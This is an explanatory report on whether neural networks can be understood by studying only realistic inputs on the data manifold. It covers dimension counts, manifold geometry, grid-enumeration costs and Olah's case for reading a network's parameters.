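# Understanding neural networks on the data manifold, and why realistic images and text still vary in very many dimensions

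## Input spaces, manifolds and dimension

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The output depends on the network's parameters, the values that training adjusts. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each label it can assign. The set of all lists a network accepts is its input space. Realistic inputs occupy only part of that space. Researchers call this part the data manifold and usually picture it as a thin, curved surface inside a much larger volume.

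Nobody can examine what a network does on every possible input, so one proposal is to explain the network only on the data manifold. Whether this is manageable depends largely on how many dimensions the manifold has, which is disputed for images and text.

The dispute belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain why networks produce the outputs they do. Three of its terms recur in this report. An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output, such as how much each pixel contributed to the label "dog". Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by reverse engineering the computation its parameters carry out, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a car, that a network represents as a separable part of its activations,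 the numbers it computes between input and output.

### When a table is possible

The most complete description of a function is a table with every input in one column and its output in the next. For a few networks, such a table more or less exists. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes seven variables, including the distance to the other aircraft, the two speeds and its own previous advice, and recommends a weak or strong turn to either side, or no manoeuvre. The original system is a set of look-up tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid of 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 points, nearly 90 million, with a separate table for each of the five possible previous advisories. The tables take up several gigabytes, which was too much for the avionics of the time. *Deep Neural Network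 Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) therefore replaced them with small neural networks and reported that in simulation these performed as well as the original.

Since the tables exist, anyone can check such networks against every entry. Boniol and colleagues took five networks from a widely used set of 45 and compared them with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of states where the right advice was to do nothing, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was to turn. Most states call for no manoeuvre, so an average over all of them would have hidden the poor agreement on turns that the exhaustive check revealed. This result doesn't refute the earlier simulations, which measured how whole encounters turned out and may have used differently trained networks.

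Even this table is complete only at its grid points. The original system rounds each real encounter to the nearest grid point, while a network also accepts everything in between. Seven variables is also very few compared with an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has three colour values at each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The number of values needed to write down an input is the ambient dimension of the input space.

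### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose every input value runs from 0 to 1, and suppose two inputs count as the same whenever they fall in the same small cell of width ε. A single axis then holds 1/ε cells. Each further axis multiplies the count by 1/ε again, so covering a space of d dimensions takes about

(1/ε)^d

cells. With ten steps per axis, ε is 0.1. Two dimensions need 10^2 = 100 cells, which would fit on a sheet of squared paper. Ten dimensions need 10^10, or ten billion. *The Curse of Dimensionality*, a textbook chapter, carries the same grid on to twenty dimensions and arrives at 10^20. A computer that could evaluate a network a billion times a second would get through the ten-dimensional grid in ten seconds. The twenty-dimensional grid would keep it busy for some 3,000 years.

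For the 224 by 224 image, the count is a 1 followed by 150,528 zeros. Even a grid with only two steps per axis, dark and light, has 2^150,528 cells, a number with more than 45,000 digits. The count stays this large because a coarser grid reduces only the base of the power, not the exponent, which equals the number of dimensions.

The mathematician Richard Bellman named this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957. In *High-Dimensional Data Analysis* (2000), the statistician David Donoho applies the phrase to three tasks that appear intractable in high dimensions: searching a space systematically, integrating a function over it, and accurately approximating a general function on it. The curse applies in full when nothing is known about the function in advance. If the function is known to be linear, d + 1 well-chosen evaluations determine it everywhere. For the image above, that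 means 150,529 evaluations, which a computer can handle easily.

The same holds for learning. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, note that the number of samples needed to estimate an arbitrary probability distribution grows exponentially with dimension, so estimation is feasible only under strong assumptions about the distribution. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), argues that every approach to interpretability must somehow overcome the same difficulty. One can do so by knowing something about the function or by restricting the set of inputs, for example to a manifold.

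### A disc with four dimensions

A greyscale picture of one pale disc on a black background, 80 pixels by 80, takes 6,400 numbers to write down pixel by pixel, so its ambient dimension is 6,400. But someone who knows that it shows a disc can reproduce it from four numbers: the disc's horizontal position, vertical position, radius and brightness. If the resolution doubles to 160 by 160, the ambient dimension rises to 25,600, but four numbers are still enough to reproduce the picture.

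A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space of some fixed dimension when you zoom in far enough on any point. The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. The disc pictures form a four-dimensional manifold in a space of 6,400 dimensions, as long as the disc stays visible and inside the frame. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data can vary, is four. Kadkhodaie and colleagues use almost the same family, but also let the background's brightness vary, which raises the intrinsic dimension to five.

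In its simplest form, the manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data are like this too. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, state that high-dimensional data of interest often lie on an unknown manifold whose dimension is lower than that of the surrounding space. In this form, the hypothesis requires only that the dimension be *lower*, so it may still be high.

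The disc manifold is curved, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of a picture with the disc on the left and one with the disc on the right shows two dim discs rather than one disc halfway across, so it doesn't belong to the family. Pixel-by-pixel distance is also a poor guide to how far the disc has moved. Donoho and Grimes show in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space* that as one copy of an object slides away from another, the distance between the two images grows at first, then levels off once the objects no longer overlap. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) notes that, for pictures of simple shapes and a large shift, the straight line in pixel space from the first picture to the last runs nearly at right angles to the manifold. Moving along that line fades one disc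 out and another in, instead of sliding a single disc across as a path on the manifold would.

Moving the disc slightly to the right lightens the pixels along its right edge and darkens those along its left edge. Moving it down does the same at the bottom and top. Enlarging it slightly lightens a thin ring around it, and increasing its brightness lightens every pixel inside it. Each of these four patterns of change is a direction in the 6,400-dimensional input space, and any small realistic change to the picture is a combination of them. Together they span the tangent space at that picture, the set of directions in which an input can change slightly and stay realistic. A different disc has a different tangent space because its edges are somewhere else.

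The remaining 6,396 dimensions of change lead out of the family. For example, lightening a single pixel in the black background produces a disc with a speck beside it, which no setting of the four numbers can reproduce. Changes that stay within the family are called on-manifold, and changes that leave it are called off-manifold. The same terms apply to the inputs that result, so the picture with the speck is off-manifold.

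The tangent space can show up in how a trained network behaves. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a denoiser, a network that takes a noisy picture and returns a cleaner one, on 100,000 of their disc pictures. (Diffusion models use denoisers to generate images by removing noise step by step.) When the noise is slight, the best possible denoiser removes the part that points off the manifold but keeps the part that lies in the tangent space, because it can't distinguish that part from a real change to the disc. If the noise has variance σ² at each pixel, the total squared error of the noisy picture is about 6,400σ², and the best possible denoiser reduces it to about 5σ², one σ² for each dimension of the manifold.

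The five directions that the trained network preserved most strongly closely matched the true tangent space. But the network also let some noise through along other directions, which were rippling patterns that followed the disc's edge and spread over the background. The number of directions it preserved rose as the noise level fell. Counting the directions a trained denoiser preserves may therefore overestimate the dimension, even in this case, where the dimension is five by construction.

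All this assumes that the disc has soft edges, because Donoho and Grimes prove that the tangent space does not exist when the edges are perfectly sharp. Shifting a sharp disc by a small amount r changes the image over an area proportional to r, and the distance between the two images is the square root of that area. If a shift of length 1 is divided into n equal steps, each step covers a distance of about √(1/n). The whole path then has a length of about n × √(1/n) = √n, which grows without limit as the steps get finer. The set of images is still continuous, but it has no tangent direction at any point. Blurring the disc slightly restores the tangent space. *Processsing Simple Geometric Attributes with Autoencoders* (2019) also blurs its discs, but for a more practical reason, so that every radius gives a different image.

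The number of dimensions can vary within a dataset. If we mix the disc pictures with a second batch that shows two discs each, a picture from the first batch can vary in four ways and a picture from the second in eight. The number of ways the data can vary around a single point is called the local intrinsic dimension. Any single figure for the whole collection would be wrong for at least one of the batches. Strictly speaking, the mixture is no longer one manifold, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues list varying dimension among the ways of relaxing the manifold hypothesis.

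### Dimension, volume and number

A set of inputs can have few dimensions, fill little of input space, or have few members. These descriptions sound similar, but none of them implies the others.

A manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it has zero volume in that space, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness takes up no volume in a room. Someone who chose the brightness of all 6,400 pixels at random would therefore never produce a disc. But they would also never land on a manifold with 6,399 dimensions, so the fact that random pixels never produce a member of some family is no evidence that the family has few dimensions. The family may even have as many dimensions as the input space. For example, the 80 by 80 pictures in which no pixel is brighter than half the maximum fill only (1/2)^6,400 of input space, roughly one part in 10^1,927, but the set has all 6,400 dimensions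 because every pixel can vary independently.

The number of distinguishable inputs depends on the resolution and on how far each quantity ranges. A single dial with a million distinguishable settings has one dimension and gives a million cases, while ten dials with two distinguishable settings each have ten dimensions but give only 1,024. Dimension determines how the count grows with resolution. If the resolution becomes ten times finer, the single dial gives ten times as many cases, and the ten dials give ten billion times as many.

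If a computer stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, there are 256^6,400 possible 80 by 80 pictures, a number with more than 15,000 digits. These pictures still form a finite set of separate points, which has dimension zero. The "dimension" of stored images therefore refers to the dimension of a continuous family that they approximate. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues set discrete data aside for separate treatment, a restriction that matters for text, which is also discrete.

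For a continuous family, the covering formula also applies on the manifold, with the intrinsic dimension in place of the ambient one. Ten steps for each of the disc's four numbers give 10^4 = 10,000 pictures, which a computer could run through a network in moments. Ten steps per pixel divide the full input space into 10^6,400 cells. Both counts use ten steps per dimension, so the difference comes entirely from the exponent. A picture with ten such discs takes forty numbers to describe, and ten steps for each already give 10^40 combinations.

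## The case for studying only realistic inputs

People train neural networks on realistic inputs and mostly use them on such inputs too. A classifier of photographs will probably never meet a picture in which every pixel is random, so the label it would assign to one matters little. On this view, someone who knew how the network behaves on the data manifold would know everything about its behaviour that matters in practice, and could ignore the rest of input space. Olah raises this as a possible objection to his own claim that interpretability must overcome the curse of dimensionality, and adds that he was once "personally quite invested in this approach".

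Another reason to study only realistic inputs is that training makes a network's outputs right on the training data but does little to constrain them on inputs far from that data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) criticises a family of attribution methods for this reason. To measure how much a group of pixels matters, these methods keep that group, fill in the remaining pixels from other images, and run the network on the resulting patchwork. The paper objects that this evaluates the network where it is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved". An explanation built on such outputs would partly describe accidents of training.

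*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) encounters the same problem when it trains several models on one task and requires them to be independent. The number of models that satisfy this requirement grows exponentially with the input dimension, but many of them could make identical predictions on every natural input and differ only off the manifold, which would defeat the purpose of having several. The paper concludes, "Only perturbations on the manifold are meaningful." This helps anyone trying to explain a network, because a single account of behaviour on realistic inputs would cover all the models that agree on those inputs.

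### Olah's 2014 essay

In his 2022 note, Olah doesn't say which earlier work he had in mind. However, his 2014 essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* uses the shape of the data to explain what networks can and can't do.

The essay begins with networks that have only a few neurons in each layer. If the inputs are points on a plane, one can draw how the network classifies every point and what each layer does to the plane. A tanh layer multiplies its input by a matrix, shifts the result, and applies the tanh function to squash each coordinate. If the matrix is invertible, the layer stretches and squeezes the plane but never cuts or folds it.

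Suppose one class is a disc of points within 1/3 of the centre, and the other is a ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from the centre. Olah shows that a network with only two neurons per layer can't classify all of these points correctly, however many layers it has. The network finally separates the classes with a straight line, but the ring still surrounds the disc after any amount of stretching and squeezing. If a layer's matrix is not invertible, the layer flattens the plane, and some points of the disc land on points of the ring. A two-neuron network in the essay still reached 80 per cent accuracy. A third neuron per layer makes the problem easy, because the network can lift the disc away from the ring and pass a flat plane between them. The proof covers tanh and a few similar functions, but not ReLU, a common alternative that sets negative values to zero and so can merge distinct points.

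Olah then argues that, for real images, if the manifold hypothesis is true, a classifier's task is "fundamentally to separate a bunch of tangled manifolds", such as one for dogs and one for cats. The way the manifolds tangle would then limit what a network of a given width can do, and a table of inputs and outputs wouldn't reveal this limit. He doubts that the cat images completely surround the dog images, and he grants that a network could classify very well while leaving small parts of the manifolds tangled together. He doesn't argue in the essay that one may ignore the rest of input space, and he gives no dimension for the manifold of real images.

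In May 2025, a commenter with the user name colah3, who identified the 2014 essay as his own, wrote in an online discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025) that he had "tried really hard to use topology" to understand networks. He had found it useful in places but had made little progress with it in a decade. He had had more success with the idea that concepts correspond to directions inside a network, and with tracing how those concepts connect. His experience counts against topology as a research strategy, at least for him, but it doesn't settle whether one can study only realistic inputs, which requires no topology.

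### Why images might form a manifold

The proposal works only if realistic inputs form a manifold. In *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) give two reasons to believe that images do.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville begin with the fact that random pixels almost never form an image. Picking each pixel uniformly at random gives something like the static on an old television with no signal. The chance of getting a face is not zero, but nobody ever sees it happen. Likewise, random letters almost never form meaningful English text. Realistic inputs therefore take up a negligible share of input space, although, as with the half-brightness pictures, this doesn't limit their dimension. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville say that this concentration is not enough, and that one must also establish that realistic examples are connected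 to one another.

Small transformations connect realistic images to one another. One can gradually dim the lights in a photograph, move or rotate an object, or change the colour of a surface, and every picture along the way is still realistic. Olah gives the same reason in a footnote to his 2014 essay, noting that such changes trace continuous curves in image space. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call the two properties sparsity and smoothness. They add that software can compress images a good deal without visibly changing them, and that generative models can produce images from far fewer numbers than the images have pixels.

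All this makes a good case that realistic images form continuous families. It doesn't limit their dimension, because every independent transformation adds a dimension. Support for a low dimension has to come from direct estimates, such as those by Pope, Zhu and colleagues in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, or from the argument that networks couldn't learn from images if the dimension were high.

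Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville also use the word "manifold" more loosely than mathematicians do. They mean a connected set of points that can be approximated well with a few degrees of freedom, and whose dimension can vary from point to point. A figure eight, for example, has one dimension almost everywhere but two at the crossing. They expect most applications to involve several manifolds, since there may be no path of realistic images between a human face and a cat's face. They concede that the assumption of a low-dimensional manifold may not always be correct or useful, but they consider it at least approximately right for images, sounds and text.

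Their chapter also assumes that the output of the function to be learned varies in interesting ways only along the manifold, or when moving from one manifold to another. This assumption is about the correct answers, such as the true label of each picture. A trained network might give the correct answer on every realistic picture and still change its output sharply as soon as a picture leaves the manifold.

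### Four ways to stay on the manifold

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so anyone who wants to study only realistic inputs still has to find a way to keep the inputs on it.

The easiest way to study a network on realistic inputs is to collect a dataset of realistic images, run the network on each one and record the output. Real photographs are realistic by definition, so this requires no model of the manifold. However, *Predicting is not Understanding* points out that even a training set covers only a subset of the manifold. A million images are enough to fill a grid with ten steps along each of six dimensions, but only about two steps along each of twenty.

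Researchers must then infer what the network does between the samples. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville illustrate the difficulty with a checkerboard. A learner who assumes only that nearby points tend to have the same colour needs at least one example from every square to get the whole board right. Researchers examining a network have much the same problem, unless they know more about how it works. A dataset also contains far more common situations than rare ones, so an average over it can hide poor performance on the rare ones, such as the turns in ACAS Xu.

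Generative models can fill the gaps between real examples. Many of them contain a decoder, a function g that turns a short list of numbers z, the image's latent coordinates, into an image. If f is the network under study, f(g(z)) depends only on z, so researchers can vary a few latent coordinates instead of many thousands of pixels and see how the output changes.

This approach misses whatever the decoder fails to produce. Some generative models produce only some of the kinds of data in their training set, a failure called mode collapse. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that various such failures arise because the model doesn't properly account for the manifold. Topology also limits a continuous decoder, because it turns a connected set of latent coordinates into a connected set of images. If faces and cats form separate manifolds, the decoder must either leave one of them out or generate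 pictures in between that are neither. *The Union of Manifolds Hypothesis* argues that image data do lie on several disjoint manifolds of different dimensions. A fixed number of latent coordinates would then be too many for some images or too few for others.

Rendering removes the dependence on a learned decoder. A researcher writes a program that draws images from chosen settings, such as an object's position, size and viewpoint. The researcher then knows the dimension and can draw rare combinations as easily as common ones. But the images vary only in the ways the researcher thought to include. A network could pass every test on rendered street scenes and still fail in fog if the program never drew any. Rendered images may also differ visibly from photographs, in which case they form a separate manifold near that of the photographs.

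The remaining option is to start from a real image and consider only small, realistic changes to it. The gradient of the network's output is a vector v that records how strongly the output responds to a slight change in each pixel. If t₁, …, t_d are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the tangent space, then the realistic part of the gradient is its projection

v_T = (v · t₁) t₁ + … + (v · t_d) t_d

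and the remainder, v − v_T, is the response to changes that leave the manifold.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a reason to discard the part of a classifier's gradient that lies outside the tangent space of the data manifold. The paper proves that if the manifold has a much lower dimension than the input space, one can construct a second classifier that agrees with a given one everywhere on the manifold but has gradients that closely match an arbitrary target. This is possible because the outputs on the manifold determine only the part of the gradient in the tangent space, and far more dimensions lie outside that space than in it. For a similar reason, *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposes judging attributions by how closely they align with the tangent space.

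The tangent space is hard to find. *Predicting is not Understanding* uses unlabelled images to prepare a function that projects any vector at a given image onto the manifold, then penalises each model by the distance between its gradient and the gradient's projection. A stricter version, which enforced the restriction to the manifold outright, failed in early experiments because the models became too difficult to train. Any error in the estimated tangent space also carries over into the explanation, and the denoiser that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained makes such errors even on simple pictures of discs. Even a perfect tangent space would describe only the immediate surroundings of one image, not what happens once the object has moved halfway across the frame.

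### Measuring small manifolds in full

Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, show how much one can learn about a manifold when its dimension is small. They use two collections of greyscale images at 64 by 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 4,096. dSprites contains computer-drawn squares, ellipses and hearts. They redraw each shape at 16 sizes, 16 orientations, 16 horizontal positions and 16 vertical positions, which gives 3 × 16^4 = 196,608 images. COIL-20 contains photographs of 20 objects on a turntable. Koulakis and Seibold take 18 views of each object, turn each view to 16 angles within the frame and scale it to 16 sizes, which gives 20 × 18 × 16^2 = 92,160 images.

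Each shape in dSprites has its own four-dimensional manifold, and each object in COIL-20 has its own three-dimensional one. Koulakis and Seibold draw the dSprites shapes at four times the final resolution and shrink them, which softens the jagged edges. This helps because, as Donoho and Grimes proved, a manifold of pictures with perfectly sharp edges has no tangent space.

A full grid makes the geometry fairly easy to compute, because it contains the neighbours of almost every picture. Let u(x) be the picture at setting x of one factor, such as horizontal position, and let h be the step between neighbouring settings. The difference

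(u(x + h) − u(x − h)) / 2h

approximates the direction in which the picture changes as that factor changes. If the pictures change smoothly enough, the error shrinks in proportion to h². A dSprites picture has four such directions, and together they span its tangent space. Their dot products with one another form a table of four rows and four columns, called the metric. It records how much the picture changes with each factor, and how far the effects of any two factors overlap.

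Koulakis and Seibold derive the volume and the curvature from the metric. Multiplying the size of a small grid cell by the square root of the metric's determinant gives the volume of the patch that the cell covers on the manifold, and adding up these volumes gives the volume of the manifold. This volume is four-dimensional, and the manifold's volume in the full input space is zero. Scalar curvature depends on how the metric changes from one picture to the next. It is 0 for a flat sheet and 2 for the surface of an ordinary sphere of radius 1.

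The third quantity is the reach, the largest distance within which every point near the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The reach is small if the manifold bends sharply anywhere or if two remote parts of it nearly touch. For two pictures p and q on a manifold with reach τ, the distance from q to the tangent space at p is at most

‖p − q‖² / 2τ.

The reach therefore also indicates how far one can trust tangent projection. Doubling the distance between the two pictures quadruples the largest possible gap between the manifold and the tangent space.

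As a check, Koulakis and Seibold estimated the curvature of spheres, a torus and a hyperboloid, for which exact formulas exist. Their estimates were substantially more accurate than those of an existing method, even though they chose that method's best settings in hindsight. The comparison was uneven, since only their method uses the grid, and they say they don't aim to compete with general estimators. No exact values exist for the images, so they tested whether the estimates stabilized as the grid became finer. Volume was the most stable. Curvature and reach fluctuated more, partly because, at a fixed image resolution, estimates made with very fine steps begin to reflect how a shape happens to fall on the pixels.

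Theorems about manifold fitting bound the largest error in reconstructing a whole manifold from n sample images. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a bound that Genovese and colleagues proved in 2012 shrinks as n^(−2/(2+d)), and one that Fefferman and colleagues proved in 2018 shrinks as n^(−1/d) when there is little noise. Both exponents depend on the intrinsic dimension d but not on the ambient dimension, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to work on the manifold. But the curse of dimensionality remains, because at a rate of n^(−1/d), halving the error takes 2^d times as many images, which is 16 times as many in four dimensions and about a million times as many in twenty.

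Koulakis and Seibold's main fitting method finds the training pictures nearest to a test picture, fits a flat d-dimensional patch through them and measures how far the test picture is from the patch. They applied it to 500 test pictures while increasing the training set from 1 to 100 per cent of the available images. They also trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each picture into ten latent coordinates and then reconstructs it. In each case they fitted a curve of the form n^(−A) to the largest error. A larger A means that the error falls faster as the training set grows.

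| Data | Fitting method | d | Exponent, Genovese | Exponent, Fefferman | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | flat patches | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| dSprites | flat patches | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | flat patches | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| dSprites | flat patches | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| COIL-20 | flat patches | 3 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
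| Sphere | flat patches | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Torus | flat patches | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

For images that vary in three or four dimensions, the Fefferman rate is closer to the measured errors than the Genovese rate. With one dimension the Genovese rate is closer, and with two the rates are identical, so Koulakis and Seibold's general conclusion that the Fefferman rate is closer seems too broad. The error fell faster than either rate on the sphere and the torus, but always more slowly than both on images. The slow decline doesn't refute the theorems, which concern other fitting methods. The experiment also doesn't test the absolute size of the bounds, because Koulakis and Seibold chose the constants afterwards to fit the measured curves. At the measured exponent of 0.22, halving the error for images that vary in only four dimensions would take about 23 times as many images. The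 β-VAE's exponent is less reliable, because a single power describes its error curve poorly.

The grid also lets researchers follow a whole manifold through a network, which Olah could do only for toy data in his essay. Koulakis and Seibold ran the pictures through the β-VAE and measured the geometry again at each layer. In the deeper layers curvature rose and reach fell, so each manifold became more intricate and came closer to crossing itself. The manifolds of different shapes or objects also moved further apart on the way to the latent coordinates. Koulakis and Seibold suggest that the network prioritizes separating the classes over preserving low-level visual changes. This interpretation may go too far, since the β-VAE is trained without class labels. The measurements only partly support the idea that the network untangles manifolds, because the manifolds moved apart without becoming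 simpler.

Koulakis and Seibold say their framework is limited to four or five dimensions. At 16 steps per factor, covering one dSprites shape takes 65,536 pictures. A fifth factor, such as brightness, would raise that to about a million, and ten factors would take about 1.1 trillion. Switching to latent coordinates wouldn't necessarily help. The β-VAE uses ten of them for pictures that vary in four ways, so a grid with 16 steps along each would also need about 1.1 trillion pictures.

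## The argument that realistic inputs still vary in too many ways

Koulakis and Seibold could map their manifolds in full because each picture varied in only three or four ways. Olah thinks realistic inputs vary in far more. In an informal 2022 note, he accepts that the data manifold has fewer dimensions than input space, but says it seems the manifold "must still be very high-dimensional" for tasks like vision or language. He gives the example of an arbitrary object entering any natural image from any side. The picture would stay realistic as the object came in, so each entrance is a way of moving along the manifold. His argument is two sentences long, and he doesn't estimate the number of dimensions.

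### Branches and dimensions

If only one object enters a scene at a time, a larger number of possible objects adds branches to the set of possible images but no dimensions. Suppose the image shows an empty street, and any of a thousand objects could enter, such as a dog from the left or a bicycle from the right. Each entrance traces a curve through input space, starting at the picture of the empty street. A thousand curves that meet at a point are still one-dimensional, and ten steps along each curve give only 10,000 pictures.

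When images form separate manifolds that don't meet, a dataset with a thousand kinds of object may have a hundred times as many manifolds as one with ten, without any manifold having more dimensions.

Each object adds a dimension only if it can vary while the others are also in the picture. If the dog and the bicycle can both be in the street, and either can move without the other, we need two numbers to describe how far each has come in, so the pictures form a surface. Ten steps for each object give 100 pictures, compared with 20 if the objects appeared only separately, each along its own curve. With n objects, the count is 10^n instead of 10n. Olah's example supports his conclusion only if the objects can appear together and move independently. This is a natural way to read it, because a dog on the left of a street rarely prevents a bicycle from appearing on the right.

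Counting dimensions at the moment objects enter the image is also slightly awkward, because the number of border pixels limits the count. A 224 by 224 image has 892 pixels along its border, or 2,676 colour values. If we ignore shadows and reflections, an object that has entered by less than a pixel changes only these values. Entering objects can therefore add at most 2,676 dimensions at that moment, however many objects there are. This is far fewer than the 150,528 dimensions of input space, but it still allows for a high-dimensional manifold.

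Images vary in more dimensions when the object is properly in view. *Visual Generalized Coordinates* (2015) studies systems of moving rigid parts, such as robot arms. It proves that if different configurations always give different images, the set of images has the same dimension as the set of configurations. An arm with two joints therefore gives a two-dimensional set of images.

A dog outside the frame does not meet the theorem's condition, because it can turn around without changing any pixels. Its posture and coat colour add to the local intrinsic dimension only when they are visible. That dimension therefore rises as the dog walks into the frame, and Olah's path leads from the empty street to images that can vary in more ways.

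### An illustrative count

To get a rough sense of scale, imagine a scene with ten objects, all in view. Each has three numbers for its position and three for its orientation. Suppose another twenty describe its appearance, such as its proportions and the colours of its parts. If everything can vary independently, the scene has

10 × (6 + 20) = 260

dimensions. This is an illustration, not a measurement. The twenty appearance numbers in particular are a guess.

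Some of the 260 numbers may be unnecessary. A plain ball looks the same however it is turned, so its three orientation numbers don't affect the picture. Objects standing on a level floor can't float or tilt, so each needs three fewer numbers, one for height and two for tilt. If all ten objects stand on the floor, the total falls to 230. Looser regularities don't reduce the dimension. Chairs are usually near tables, but a chair that can stand anywhere near a table still needs its own numbers for position.

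The count also omits some sources of variation. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (2025) notes that even a single light source can add two dimensions. A dog bending each of its legs, or a tree's leaves moving more or less separately, can add more. The paper describes the number of dimensions for one object as rather high, but still minor compared with the number of dimensions of the image. The 260 dimensions for the ten objects are also less than 0.2 per cent of the image's 150,528. A manifold can therefore have far fewer dimensions than its input space and still have hundreds.

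Much of the older work on image manifolds deals with fewer dimensions because it holds the scene fixed. *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds* (2011), for instance, defines an image articulation manifold as the images produced by varying a few quantities, such as pose, lighting and viewing angle, in a fixed three-dimensional scene. Olah's example also lets the contents of the scene vary. Whether a low dimension found for a fixed scene carries over to ordinary photographs depends on how many of those contents vary independently.

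### What it would cost to try every combination

A grid over the manifold contains (1/ε)^d pictures. The table below generously assumes a perfect set of d coordinates for the manifold and a computer that evaluates the network a billion times a second. The values of d are 26, 43 and 130, which are published estimates for image datasets, and 260, which is the illustrative count above.

| Dimensions | Evaluations, ten steps per axis | Time | Evaluations, two steps per axis | Time |
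|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 10^26 | 3 billion years | 67 million | 0.07 seconds |
| 43 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 years | 9 trillion | 2.4 hours |
| 130 | 10^130 | 3 × 10^113 years | 10^39 | 4 × 10^22 years |
| 260 | 10^260 | 3 × 10^243 years | 2 × 10^78 | 6 × 10^61 years |

At 130 dimensions, enumeration is infeasible even with two steps per axis. At 26 or 43 dimensions, it is easy with two steps per axis but infeasible with ten. In a year, the same computer could cover 16 dimensions at ten steps per axis, or 54 at two. So calling the inputs "very high-dimensional" doesn't show that enumeration fails unless one also says how finely the network needs to be checked.

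Two steps per axis is very coarse. It amounts to trying an object on the left and on the right, in a light colour and a dark one, and nowhere in between. The gaps also grow with the number of dimensions. If each axis has length 1 and each test picture sits at the centre of its cell, the corner of a cell is

(ε/2) × √d

away from the nearest test picture. With two steps per axis and 26 dimensions, this comes to about 1.27, which is more than the full length of an axis. If the network's output changes in a simple way between test pictures, the coarse grid may be good enough. If the output goes back and forth like the colours of a checkerboard, the grid will miss most of what happens, and its results alone can't reveal which of these is the case.

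Somebody also has to interpret the results. Reading 67 million outputs at one a second would take more than two years without a break. A computer can search them instead, and Boniol and colleagues used one to do this for ACAS Xu, but they had the original tables to compare the outputs against. Photographs have no such tables, so somebody would have to supply the right answers.

All these counts assume that any combination of settings could matter. If the output were a sum of separate contributions from the 260 numbers, ten evaluations per number would be enough, or 2,600 in total. If the numbers interacted only in pairs, there would be 33,670 pairs with 100 combinations each, or about 3.4 million evaluations. As with linear functions, knowing how the network combines its inputs can make most of the evaluations unnecessary, but researchers need a way to find that out.

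### Reading the parameters

Olah lists three ways around the difficulty. One is to study toy networks with so few inputs that they are easy to understand fully, which he describes as "dodging the problem". Another is to study a network only near one input. His example is saliency maps, which show an attribution for each pixel. The gradient behind many such maps takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, whatever the dimension of the manifold, but it describes the network's behaviour only very close to one image.

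Olah favours the remaining answer, which is to read the parameters. For example, a short program might go through a list of numbers and keep the largest it has seen so far. A programmer can tell that it works on lists of a thousand numbers without running it on any of them. The code is only a few lines long, however many possible lists there are. Olah says code gives a "non-exponential description of the program's behavior". A network's parameters are also a finite description, and he proposes reading them the same way. He sets out the correspondence between programs and networks roughly as follows.

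| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled program | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much work such reading can save. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so they could also test every one. On average the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

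Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do it from their parameters. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to give each item in its input a weight. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network outputs the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all possible inputs.

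The brute-force proof, which runs every input, takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's computation splits into a few separate paths to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on the ones that stand in for a given input, it must also be right on that input. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. Proofs that rely on the whole explanation take about 2^21 operations, but one of the best guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

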